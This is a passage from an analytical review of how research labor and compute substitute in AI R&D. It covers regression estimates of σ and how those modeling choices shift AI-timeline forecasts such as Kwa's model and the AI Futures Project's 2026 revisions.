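That regression treats a unit of compute as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. But if researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the largest training runs, each experiment needs more compute as those runs grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

E = x · C/T

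T is training compute, and x is the gain from being able to extrapolate from smaller experiments. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the largest run is just as informative, x is 1,000. Its exact value has no effect on the estimate of σ as long as it stays constant. With E in place of C, the same derivation gives:

ln(C/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) · ln T + constant

The estimate of σ was now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for data errors. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labor and experiments perfect complements.

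The same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of compute halves, and a company doubles its staff and uses eight times as much compute for both research and training. Compute per employee has quadrupled while its price relative to wages has halved, so σ is 2. But each near-frontier experiment now needs eight times as much compute at half the price, so it costs four times as much. The company runs the same number of experiments as before with twice the staff. Experiments per employee have therefore halved while their price has quadrupled, so σ is 0.5.

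In both calculations, the company's spending on compute quadruples while its spending on wages doubles. The calculations differ only in whether compute got cheaper or more expensive.

The raw-compute version assumes that small experiments stay just as useful however large the leading models become, while the near-frontier version assumes that the size needed for a useful experiment grows in proportion to those models. The truth is probably in between, but averaging the two estimates would not give the right σ. If x in the example rose with the square root of training compute, each useful experiment would be 1.4 times as expensive, yet the company would run 1.4 times as many per employee, which no positive σ can explain.

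### How useful small experiments are

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some support to the near-frontier version. It presents evidence, partly from extrapolation, that two changes could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from the LSTM, an older type of language model, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes save more compute in larger runs, so a researcher who tested them at a single small size would have underestimated them. But researchers can test a method at several small sizes and extend the trend, which makes large experiments less necessary.

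AI agents may be worse at this than people. *MLS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on five language-model pretraining tasks, normally giving them three full-size training runs. The agents generally got worse results when they could divide the compute from two of those runs among experiments of any size. If this continues, replacing human researchers with AI would make large experiments more important, though newer models may already do better.

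### The same data on both sides

The most serious weakness is the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. This makes C/T the same every year, so the near-frontier regression contains no information about how many experiments companies ran. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation. Since C is T/3, the left-hand side is ln T − ln L − ln 3. With ln T also on the right, only headcount is left to explain. The regression then effectively tests whether companies with a given amount of training compute employ fewer people when wages are high relative to compute prices. The estimate was near zero, which means they did not. The R² of 0.98 is largely a result of having ln T on both sides.

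This also undermines an argument for preferring the near-frontier version. When Whitfill and Wu first posted their results online, they leaned toward that version because adding training compute should not have changed σ if the raw-compute version were correct, though they noted that this argument was far from conclusive. Because research compute was calculated from training compute, adding training compute could change σ substantially even if the raw-compute version were correct. The paper doesn't choose between the two versions.

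Better data on research compute could change both estimates. The shares that Denain and Wu found imply that OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent between 3.4 and 9.4 times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs, rather than a third as much. A commenter on the online version pointed out that the method implies OpenAI's research compute cost about $30 million, when the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024.

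The authors replied that an error of constant size only changes the constant term. This is correct, and the separate constant for each company also absorbs permanent differences between companies. A bigger problem arises if the ratio of research compute to training compute changes over time. If research compute actually rose by 1% relative to training compute for every 1% rise in w/p, both estimates of σ would increase by 1, to 3.58 for raw compute and to 0.90, close to a Cobb-Douglas function, for near-frontier. OpenAI's ratio clearly changed in 2025, when its R&D compute grew much faster than its training runs.

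### Checks on the estimates

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Regression | Observations | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
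| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

Standard errors of this kind tend to be too small when the data cover only four companies. Even if they are accurate here, the raw-compute estimate for 2020 onward is compatible with a σ below 1.

The check with local wages addresses a different problem. Companies choose pay and compute together, so if better tools make researchers more productive, a company might offer them both higher salaries and more compute, and this would look like substitution in the regression. Whitfill and Wu used the general pay of skilled workers near each company to predict the part of the company's wages that it did not choose. The results hardly changed, although local pay was a much weaker predictor in the near-frontier version.

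The last row of the table comes from an objection in the online discussion. Better algorithms let researchers run the same experiment with less compute, so the effective price of compute fell faster than chip prices did. The authors agreed and assumed that software efficiency doubled every eight months, which cut the raw-compute σ from 2.58 to 0.89. The paper describes the estimates as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 would make labor and compute slight complements.

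The adjustment seems to contain a mistake, however. The equation in the reply lowers the price of compute to reflect better software but does not raise each company's effective compute. Doing both would give a σ of roughly 1.5, judging from the two published slopes. σ should stay above 1 in any case, because companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, and a faster fall in its effective price doesn't change what they spent. Adjusting for better software therefore weakens the evidence for substitution but doesn't reverse it.

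The near-frontier estimate barely moves because better software doesn't change the number of near-frontier experiments.

### Whether companies minimize costs

Another commenter doubted that companies choose their inputs as the model assumes. The commenter guessed that Anthropic would get 1.5 times the output from twice as many researchers, but only 1.18 times from twice as many chips. By those figures, labor is about 2.5 times as important as compute, so a company minimizing its costs would spend about 2.5 times as much on staff as on compute. The commenter thought Anthropic spent only 0.28 times as much on staff as on compute, about a ninth of the ratio the model implies.

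A reply used better figures from OpenAI, which spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. That ratio of 0.7 reduces the discrepancy to a factor of 3.5. Changing σ cannot remove the rest, because the rule that spending should match importance holds for any σ. Either the guesses about output are wrong, or companies face costs missing from the wage and price data.

Fast hiring is a likely source of such costs. A company that doubles its staff every year has to train and manage the newcomers, so an extra employee costs more than their wage. If these costs grew as AI companies expanded, labor became more expensive than the data show, and part of the shift toward compute was a response to that increase. The true σ would then be lower than 2.58. The authors accepted that hiring costs and bulk discounts on chips could bias their results, and suggested including the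 previous year's headcount as a partial correction.

Companies may also buy chips for reasons unrelated to current research, such as serving customers or preparing for when AI can do the research itself. Like the manufacturing data, their spending shows only how well ordinary workers can replace another input, not how well AI that is fast or superhuman could.

### Earlier estimates

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, compared published computer vision models, 96 that classify images and 40 that detect objects. They measured how much each model improved on the baseline models its contemporaries used, and related that improvement to the model's training compute and its authors' skill. This method did not require them to assume that companies minimize costs. To measure skill, they trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine-learning papers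 to predict citations and journal quality from the authors' records.

With both tasks combined, 1% more compute was associated with 0.15% to 0.18% more progress, and 1% more human skill with 0.28% to 0.30% more. Across all their models, the estimates imply that a company should spend 29% to 44% of its research budget on compute. To estimate σ, they added a term to the model, the squared difference between the logarithms of skill and compute, whose coefficient is zero if σ is 1. Their estimates of σ clustered tightly around 1 and were slightly above 1 for the tasks with the most data.

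This is the most direct support for a Cobb-Douglas function, but its compute data cover what each team used to train its published model, not what it used for experiments. A larger training run improves accuracy even with no new ideas, so the estimates mix the effects of research and scale. The test for σ is also an approximation that works well only near σ = 1, so it is less reliable for ruling out strong complements.

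In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) also used a Cobb-Douglas function, but they assumed its σ of 1 instead of testing it. They set the exponent on labor at 0.8 because American research and development firms pay employees about 80% of their value added, which left 0.2 for compute. Computing power has doubled about every two years, and raising it to the power 0.2 gives a doubling every ten years. This matches the growth of AI papers and patents over five decades fairly well. By their measure, AI benchmark scores doubled much faster, every 2.5 to 3 years, perhaps because a growing share of the world's computing power went to AI.

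An exponent of 0.2 is probably too low for an AI company today. Value added leaves out services a firm buys, so rented compute would not count toward compute's share. Anthropic's spending suggests a much higher figure. According to Epoch AI, the company spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on serving its models. Even if the remaining $2.9 billion had all gone to researchers, compute would have made up 59% of research spending.

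Compute's share therefore seems to have risen well above both earlier estimates as compute got cheaper. A σ above 1 in raw compute would explain this rise, but the need for larger experiments would explain it equally well, and the figures come from different kinds of organizations.

### Newer work

No later study appears to have replaced these estimates. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the pair's findings as inconclusive. They say it remains unclear whether research needs more experiment compute as training runs grow, and they have no data on how much companies spend on running AI researchers.

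Cunningham and colleagues partly avoid the problem by estimating how much research productivity rises each time AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point raised productivity by at least 15%. Reports from engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and there are signs that it is increasing. The calculation doesn't require a current value for σ, but σ still matters for any forecast that extends the 9% figure, because it determines how quickly the gain per point would shrink if AI labor grew while compute did not.

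### Randomized budgets

A company could measure σ directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. Random assignment matters because successful projects tend to attract resources. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) illustrates this with AI coding agents. Across 312 runs, those that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55 even when the agent and model were the same. But the agents chose how much to use, and an agent may continue because its search is going well.

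Cunningham and colleagues note that such experiments would be expensive with human teams and suggest two cheaper alternatives. One is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers could show how important each input is today but would reveal little about σ. With equal weights, doubling labor raises research output 1.41-fold at σ = 1 and 1.33-fold at σ = 0.5, a difference too small for managers to guess reliably. With a hundred times the labor, output would rise tenfold at σ = 1 and twofold at σ = 0.5.

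Their other suggestion, using AI labor in place of people, makes such large differences affordable. An experimenter could start with Jaffe and Sherburn's setup for measuring research taste, which has a fixed budget of 40 hours of chip time, and randomly assign 4, 40 or 400 hours to groups of 1, 10 or 100 AI researchers working on the same problem. Larger groups would also lose more to duplicated work, so the experiment would need to separate that loss from the effect of a compute shortage, for example by giving some groups abundant chips.

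Another difficulty is that AI agents that can't design good experiments will gain little from extra chips, whatever σ is for better researchers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports an early test that reran eight research projects by AI agents three times each on much faster chips. The average score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and the paper concludes that poor experimental design was the limiting factor, not compute. However, the scores came from an automated review of the agents' papers and did not measure algorithmic progress.

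Randomizing labor and compute alone would not show why the two regressions disagree. If the largest training run stays the same size, the number of near-frontier experiments is proportional to research compute, so both versions predict the same results. An experimenter would also have to vary the size of the final run that the research is meant to improve. Teams could receive the same compute for experiments but develop methods for final runs 10, 100 or 1,000 times as large as their biggest test. If their improvements shrank sharply as the final run grew, that would favor the near-frontier version. Academic groups could do this with small models, but only a leading company could check whether the result holds at the scale of its own training runs.

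## How the choices move forecast dates

Until companies run such experiments, modelers have to choose a research equation largely by judgment. An imaginary company shows what each choice is worth in time. Its serial labor suddenly rises tenfold and stays ten times as high as planned, while its compute follows the old path. Before the change, software efficiency was growing 5x a year, and the difficulty exponent, β, is 0.5. If research effort is m times what it would have been, software efficiency ends up m^(1/β) times as high. The company's lead over its old path, in years, therefore approaches:

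ln m / (β · ln 5)

| Research equation | Effort, m | Software lead after one year | Eventual software lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor only | 10x | 2.2 years | 2.9 years |
| Cobb-Douglas, equal weights | 3.2x | 1.0 years | 1.4 years |
| CES, ρ = −0.155, equal weights | 2.9x | 0.9 years | 1.3 years |
| CES, ρ = −1, equal weights | 1.8x | 0.5 years | 0.7 years |
| Compute only | 1x | None | None |

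The same event can move the forecast date by almost three years or not at all, depending on the equation. But the Cobb-Douglas function and the AI Futures Model's median, which Kwa and Lifland have argued over, give results less than seven weeks apart. Changing β has a larger effect. Setting it to 1 reduces the Cobb-Douglas lead from 1.4 years to 0.7, about the same as the lead with strong complements at β = 0.5.

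These are leads in software. Most milestones depend on effective compute, which also grows as companies buy chips. If effective compute grows 13x a year, as Kwa assumes, the eventual lead is 1.8 years with labor only and 0.9 years under Cobb-Douglas.

This comparison is simplified because it holds the multiplier constant. In a full model, AI's contribution keeps rising and each improvement adds more labor, so the difference between the equations' results grows. A tenfold rise in serial labor is also a large gain to expect from AI before it can do all the coding, since achieving that rise at λ = 0.5 takes a hundred times as many coders.

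### Why the superhuman coder moved by five years

The AI 2027 timelines model used labor only, and its successor adds experiment compute and diminishing returns. The AI Futures Project ran both with Lifland's median parameters and compared the dates for a superhuman coder. The old model gave January 2027 if time horizons grow faster than exponentially and September 2028 if they grow exponentially. The new one gave December 2031. For the five-year gap between the first date and the last, the group published this breakdown:

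| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Weaker effect of AI assistance before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Experiment compute added as an input | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and human labor | 1 year |
| Other parameter estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

The two years in the first row arise because the old model left out diminishing returns and gave too much uplift to the AI systems of the next few years. The old model assumed that an AI halfway to the superhuman coder, measured in factors of ten of effective compute, would also be halfway there in the logarithm of uplift. If the superhuman coder speeds up software progress 5x, an AI at the halfway point would already speed it up 2.2x. About half of the excess uplift came from a bug in how the model filled in these intermediate values, and the rest from the choice of method.

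The one-year shift from including experiment compute is about the same as in the imaginary company example, where going from labor only to a CES function with ρ = −0.155 cuts the company's lead in effective compute from 1.8 years to 0.8. The match is partly luck, because labor in the real model rises gradually and by different amounts.

Such a breakdown also depends on the order in which modelers make the changes. Raising β from 0.5 to 1 shortens the imaginary company's software lead by 1.4 years if labor is the only input, but by only 0.7 years if compute already has equal weight. If the AI Futures Project had added experiment compute first, it might have attributed a smaller share of the delay to diminishing returns.

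The group considers its modeling improvements a bigger reason for its change of view than all the evidence that had come in since AI 2027. New measurements contributed little to the revision. 80% time horizons grew more slowly than Lifland's earlier parameters implied, which accounts for about 0.6 years of the delay.

### Kwa's eight parameters

Kwa's simpler model, which he describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has two equations:

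dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^a · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (H / (C · S))^v)

L is the number of human researchers, spread over the tasks that AI cannot do, and a is the exponent on labor. The second equation is the logistic curve for f, the share of research tasks that AI can do. In this equation, C · S is effective compute, H is the halfway point and v is the speed of automation.

Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses, which he took from other timeline models and from asking around.

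| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Share of tasks AI could do in January 2026, f | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labor's share of the two exponents, a/(a + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Sum of the two exponents, a + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty exponent, β | 0.3 to 1 |

Each simulation draws its parameters independently from triangular distributions, which fall to zero at the ends of each range.

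The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. METR gives the date as late 2032 in the introduction and mid-2032 in the results, and Kwa advises against putting much weight on the exact figure. By 2035, most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times today's research output.

A rough hand calculation shows where the date comes from. Under the second equation, effective compute must grow by a factor of 165^(1/v) for automation to rise from 37.5%, the middle of Kwa's range, to 99%. The table assumes that effective compute keeps growing 13x a year from January 2026 and that 1/v is 2.85 unless stated otherwise.

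| Case | Date |
|---|---|
| Middle values | September 2031 |
| Fastest automation, 1/v = 1.5 | End of 2028 |
| Slowest automation, 1/v = 4.2 | Spring 2034 |
| AI could do 25% of tasks at the start | Spring 2032 |
| AI could do 50% of tasks at the start | Early 2031 |
| Milestone is 90% automation instead of 99% | Early 2029 |

Kwa's median is later than September 2031 mainly because growth in compute and hiring slows after 2029. Changing only the speed of automation moves the date by more than five years. As the last row shows, lowering the milestone from 99% to 90% brings the date forward by almost three years, more than most disputes about labor and compute would move it, so comparing forecasts with different milestones can mislead.

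### Why labor's share hardly matters to Kwa's dates

Kwa's sensitivity analysis varies one parameter at a time and draws the others at random. β and the slowness of automation delay 99% automation the most, and the remaining parameters have modest effects. A β of 0.9 pushes the median date only to 2034. Slow automation alone pushes it into 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6. At that value, effective compute must grow 37-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%. Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 requires both a high β and slow automation, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

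Labor's share matters less than β, even though AI enters the model only through labor. METR attributes this to fast growth in both labor and compute. When AI can do half the tasks and effective compute grows 13x a year, automation raises the labor on each remaining task by about 1.6x a year at the middle value of v. With hiring included, labor grows 3.1x a year, compared with 2.6x for compute. Raising labor's share from 0.12 to 0.35 therefore increases the growth of research effort only from 2.4x to 2.5x a year.

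Research labor and experiment compute still grow at roughly similar rates during the slowdown after 2029. By then AI does most of the tasks, so automation adds more labor each year and makes up for slower hiring. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and software still grows 5x a year, labor grows about 2.3x a year and compute 2x.

The result depends on those input paths, so it is of little use for predicting what happens if one input stalls. If compute stopped growing, a company with a labor share of 0.35 would keep almost three times as much of its growth in research effort as a company with a share of 0.12. Whitfill and colleagues make forecasts for this kind of case, in which compute growth slows.

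Kwa's distribution also looks too narrow. The triangular ranges exclude any value beyond their ends, such as a β of 1.2, and because each value is drawn independently, several unfavorable ones rarely occur together. But a single error, such as overestimating how fast software has been improving, could move several of the guesses in the same direction. Kwa would have liked to test the model on earlier years, but AI did too little research before 2025 for the model's main effect to show up.

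### The shape of the horizon trend

Kwa left time horizons out largely because of one parameter in the AI Futures Model, the doubling difficulty growth factor, which by his account could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Its effect depends on the horizon that the milestone requires. The table assumes that the 80% horizon is 5.4 hours today, a fifth of METR's latest 50% horizon, and that the next doubling takes four months. It shows how long it takes to reach the required horizon if each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

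| Required 80% horizon | 10% less each time | Same each time | 10% more each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 1.4 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| One working year | 2.0 years | 2.8 years | 4.2 years |
| 100 working years | 2.7 years | 5.1 years | 10.8 years |

The shape of the trend changes the date by about eight months for a requirement of one month, and by eight years for a requirement of 100 years. Forecasters consider both requirements possible. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo wondered whether one month at 80% reliability would be enough for an Automated Coder or it would take 100 years.

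Kokotajlo also tried replacing the faster-than-exponential trend in his own settings with an exponential one, which moved his date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. With the shorter doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the exponential trend gave 2030. None of the equations for labor and compute in the first table would move a date by five years on its own, unless the forecaster left out one of the inputs.

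### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts repeatedly since then. These are the forecasters' medians for the Automated Coder, including their adjustments for things the model leaves out:

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | — |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | — |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

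In his December post, Lifland forecast mid-2032, more than a year later than the model's output with his parameters. He added the extra time mostly to account for unknown flaws in the model and possible shortages of training data.

The April revision came almost entirely from time horizons. Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to a newer version of METR's measurements, added three recent models and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one, which removed another 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time. The research equation did not contribute to the revision, so the year-and-a-half change in the forecasts provides no new evidence about β or ρ.

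In August, Lifland and colleagues changed the method itself by giving the most weight to coding uplift. They extrapolate uplift minus one until it reaches the level required for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2x at the time, that uplift minus one doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder required an uplift of 20x. On these estimates, uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

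| Assumption | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32x, as in the full model | September 2028 |
| Uplift of 1.2x in August 2026 | May 2029 |
| Uplift of 4x in August 2026 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |

The main advantage of the method is that the required uplift, which replaces the required horizon, moves the forecast date by only about four months. Its weakness is the starting uplift, which is uncertain. The 1.2x figure was the top of the range in a METR study that probably underestimated uplift, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The 4x figure was the geometric mean in an Anthropic staff survey, and staff may well exaggerate.

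The doubling time rests on the same kind of evidence. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies that uplift minus one doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey was about a model unusually far ahead of Anthropic's trend. The 1.25x figure was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4x figure was a geometric mean, so part of the rise may come from the difference between the surveys.

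The AI Futures Project says the full model uses uplift to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The modelers specify today's uplift and its doubling time, and fit the curve of coding automation to both. One alternative version bases the requirement on time horizons, and another bases it on the leading company's revenue, which has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each forecaster combines the three versions using their own weights.

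Kokotajlo found it striking that all three versions gave him nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, mainly because the versions differ only in how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires. They all use the same research equation to calculate when a company will have that much, so an error in β, λ or ρ would affect all three dates. The modelers also admit that they may have unconsciously favored parameters that fit their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his.

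The August version also corrected a form of double counting. The old code assumed that AI was not yet speeding up progress. Suppose horizons double every four months and effective compute grows 20x a year, but would have grown 13x without AI. A modeler who attributes the horizon trend to 13x growth will conclude that eight more doublings need about a 930-fold increase in effective compute. At the actual rate of 20x a year, that increase takes 27 months, but eight doublings at the observed pace take 32. The error grows as AI speeds up research, and correcting it pushes dates later.

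The other main change, simulating the leading model's training run, mostly affects what happens after the Automated Coder. The forecasters also clarified that their dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

As a separate check, Lifland and Kokotajlo compare events with the AI 2027 scenario. In February, they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to 75%, which would put the arrival of the Automated Coder in mid-2027. This method needs no research equation, but it assumes that the shape of the scenario's speed-up was right and only its pace was wrong.

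The forecasters still disagree widely. In August, Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Kokotajlo's from January 2027 to April 2030. The AI Futures Project told a reader in the spring that much of the gap between Kokotajlo and Lifland came from intuition. Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents was leading to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland felt it would take longer.

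### After METR's report on Anthropic

The latest forecasts are from November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. All the forecasters in Lifland and colleagues' update now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

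They used several methods, most of which leave out any further acceleration from AI:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many of its research tasks AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the rise in uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending self-reported labor uplift | Mid-2028 |
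| AI Futures Model, keeping simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last row deserves the least trust. Speed-ups that large were rare even with Kokotajlo's settings, so keeping only those simulations selects unusual combinations of parameters from the edge of distributions that were mostly guesses. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the dates moved later, because AI's contribution then had to have grown more slowly. They looked into why their model had made the observed speed-ups so unlikely but reached no firm conclusion, and if the model's structure is wrong, filtering the simulations will not fix it.

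Karthik Tadepalli, who had earlier endorsed METR's findings, argues against the new dates in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. If Anthropic's experiment compute is at twice its trend level, Greenblatt's model predicts a 1.24x speed-up in overall progress with no change in AI's contribution.

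That is less than Tadepalli would need to show that compute matters as much as AI. If the two effects multiply, a 2x speed-up would still leave a factor of 1.6 for causes other than compute, close to the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. If the speed-up were only 1.3x, the bottom of METR's range, the extra compute would explain nearly all of it.

His stronger objection uses the parallel penalty. A 1.6x speed-up from AI requires a serial labor uplift of about 7x in Greenblatt's model. At λ = 0.5, that uplift is equivalent to a 49-fold increase in staff, so Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median answer was to give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of their team's compute, to keep frontier AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Either answer implies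 a serial uplift of about 1.3x, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

The two figures are not directly comparable. GPT-5.2 was already a useful coding assistant, so the answers leave out whatever uplift it provided, and OpenAI may benefit less from AI than Anthropic does. But even if GPT-5.2 gave a serial uplift of 1.5x, the total would be about 2x, far below 7x. Anyone who accepts METR's estimate needs to explain this gap, perhaps by arguing that AI improves research taste as well as speeding up work.

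Others have moved only part of the way toward the new dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's findings and reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is limited evidence against a high β, because while effort is rising quickly, the effect of a high β takes a year or more to become obvious.

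### Before and after coding is automated

The choice of research equation matters more for forecasts of the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone than for forecasts of Automated Coder. The equations with two inputs all give similar results until AI can do all the coding. After that, labor can grow far faster than the supply of chips, and the results diverge. The table shows research effort with equal weights, fixed compute and no change in research taste.

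| Parallel uplift | λ = 0.75, ρ = 0 | λ = 0.5, ρ = 0 | λ = 0.5, ρ = −0.155 | λ = 0.5, ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.19x | 1.19x | 1.17x |
| 32x (Automated Coder in the full model) | 3.7x | 2.4x | 2.2x | 1.7x |
| 1 million x | 178x | 32x | 13x | 2x |

At β = 0.5, choosing ρ = −1 instead of Cobb-Douglas changes the eventual software lead by about a week when the uplift is 2x and by more than three years when it is a million. The choice of λ also matters more at higher uplifts, changing effort by 9% at 2x and almost sixfold at a million.

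These parameters can still mislead a forecaster earlier, because the same λ is used to convert today's survey answers into serial uplift, as the dispute over Anthropic shows. But an error in λ or ρ changes the forecast date of the Automated Coder only a little compared with an error in the uplift's doubling time, and has a much larger effect on the forecast time between the Automated Coder and superintelligence.

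In the AI Futures Model, the length of the takeoff depends at first on how much a shortage of experiment compute slows a company with abundant coders, and on how good AI's research taste is when coding becomes fully automated. Later, it depends mostly on whether there is a taste-only singularity, in which improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI's uplift faster than the last. In the December 2025 version with Lifland's parameters, this happened in 38% of simulations. In the median case, with improvements in taste alone, each doubling took 20% longer than the last. Compute growth and the remaining gains from coding make takeoff faster than these figures imply.

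The forecasters then adjust the output by hand, mostly to account for what the research equation leaves out. In December, Lifland raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder from 43% to 60%, mainly because AI could also speed up the design and production of chips. In August, Halstead capped the length of the takeoff in most simulations for the same reason. In a quarter of them, he also imposed a minimum of six months, in case research includes steps that can't be done in parallel, however many AI workers there are.
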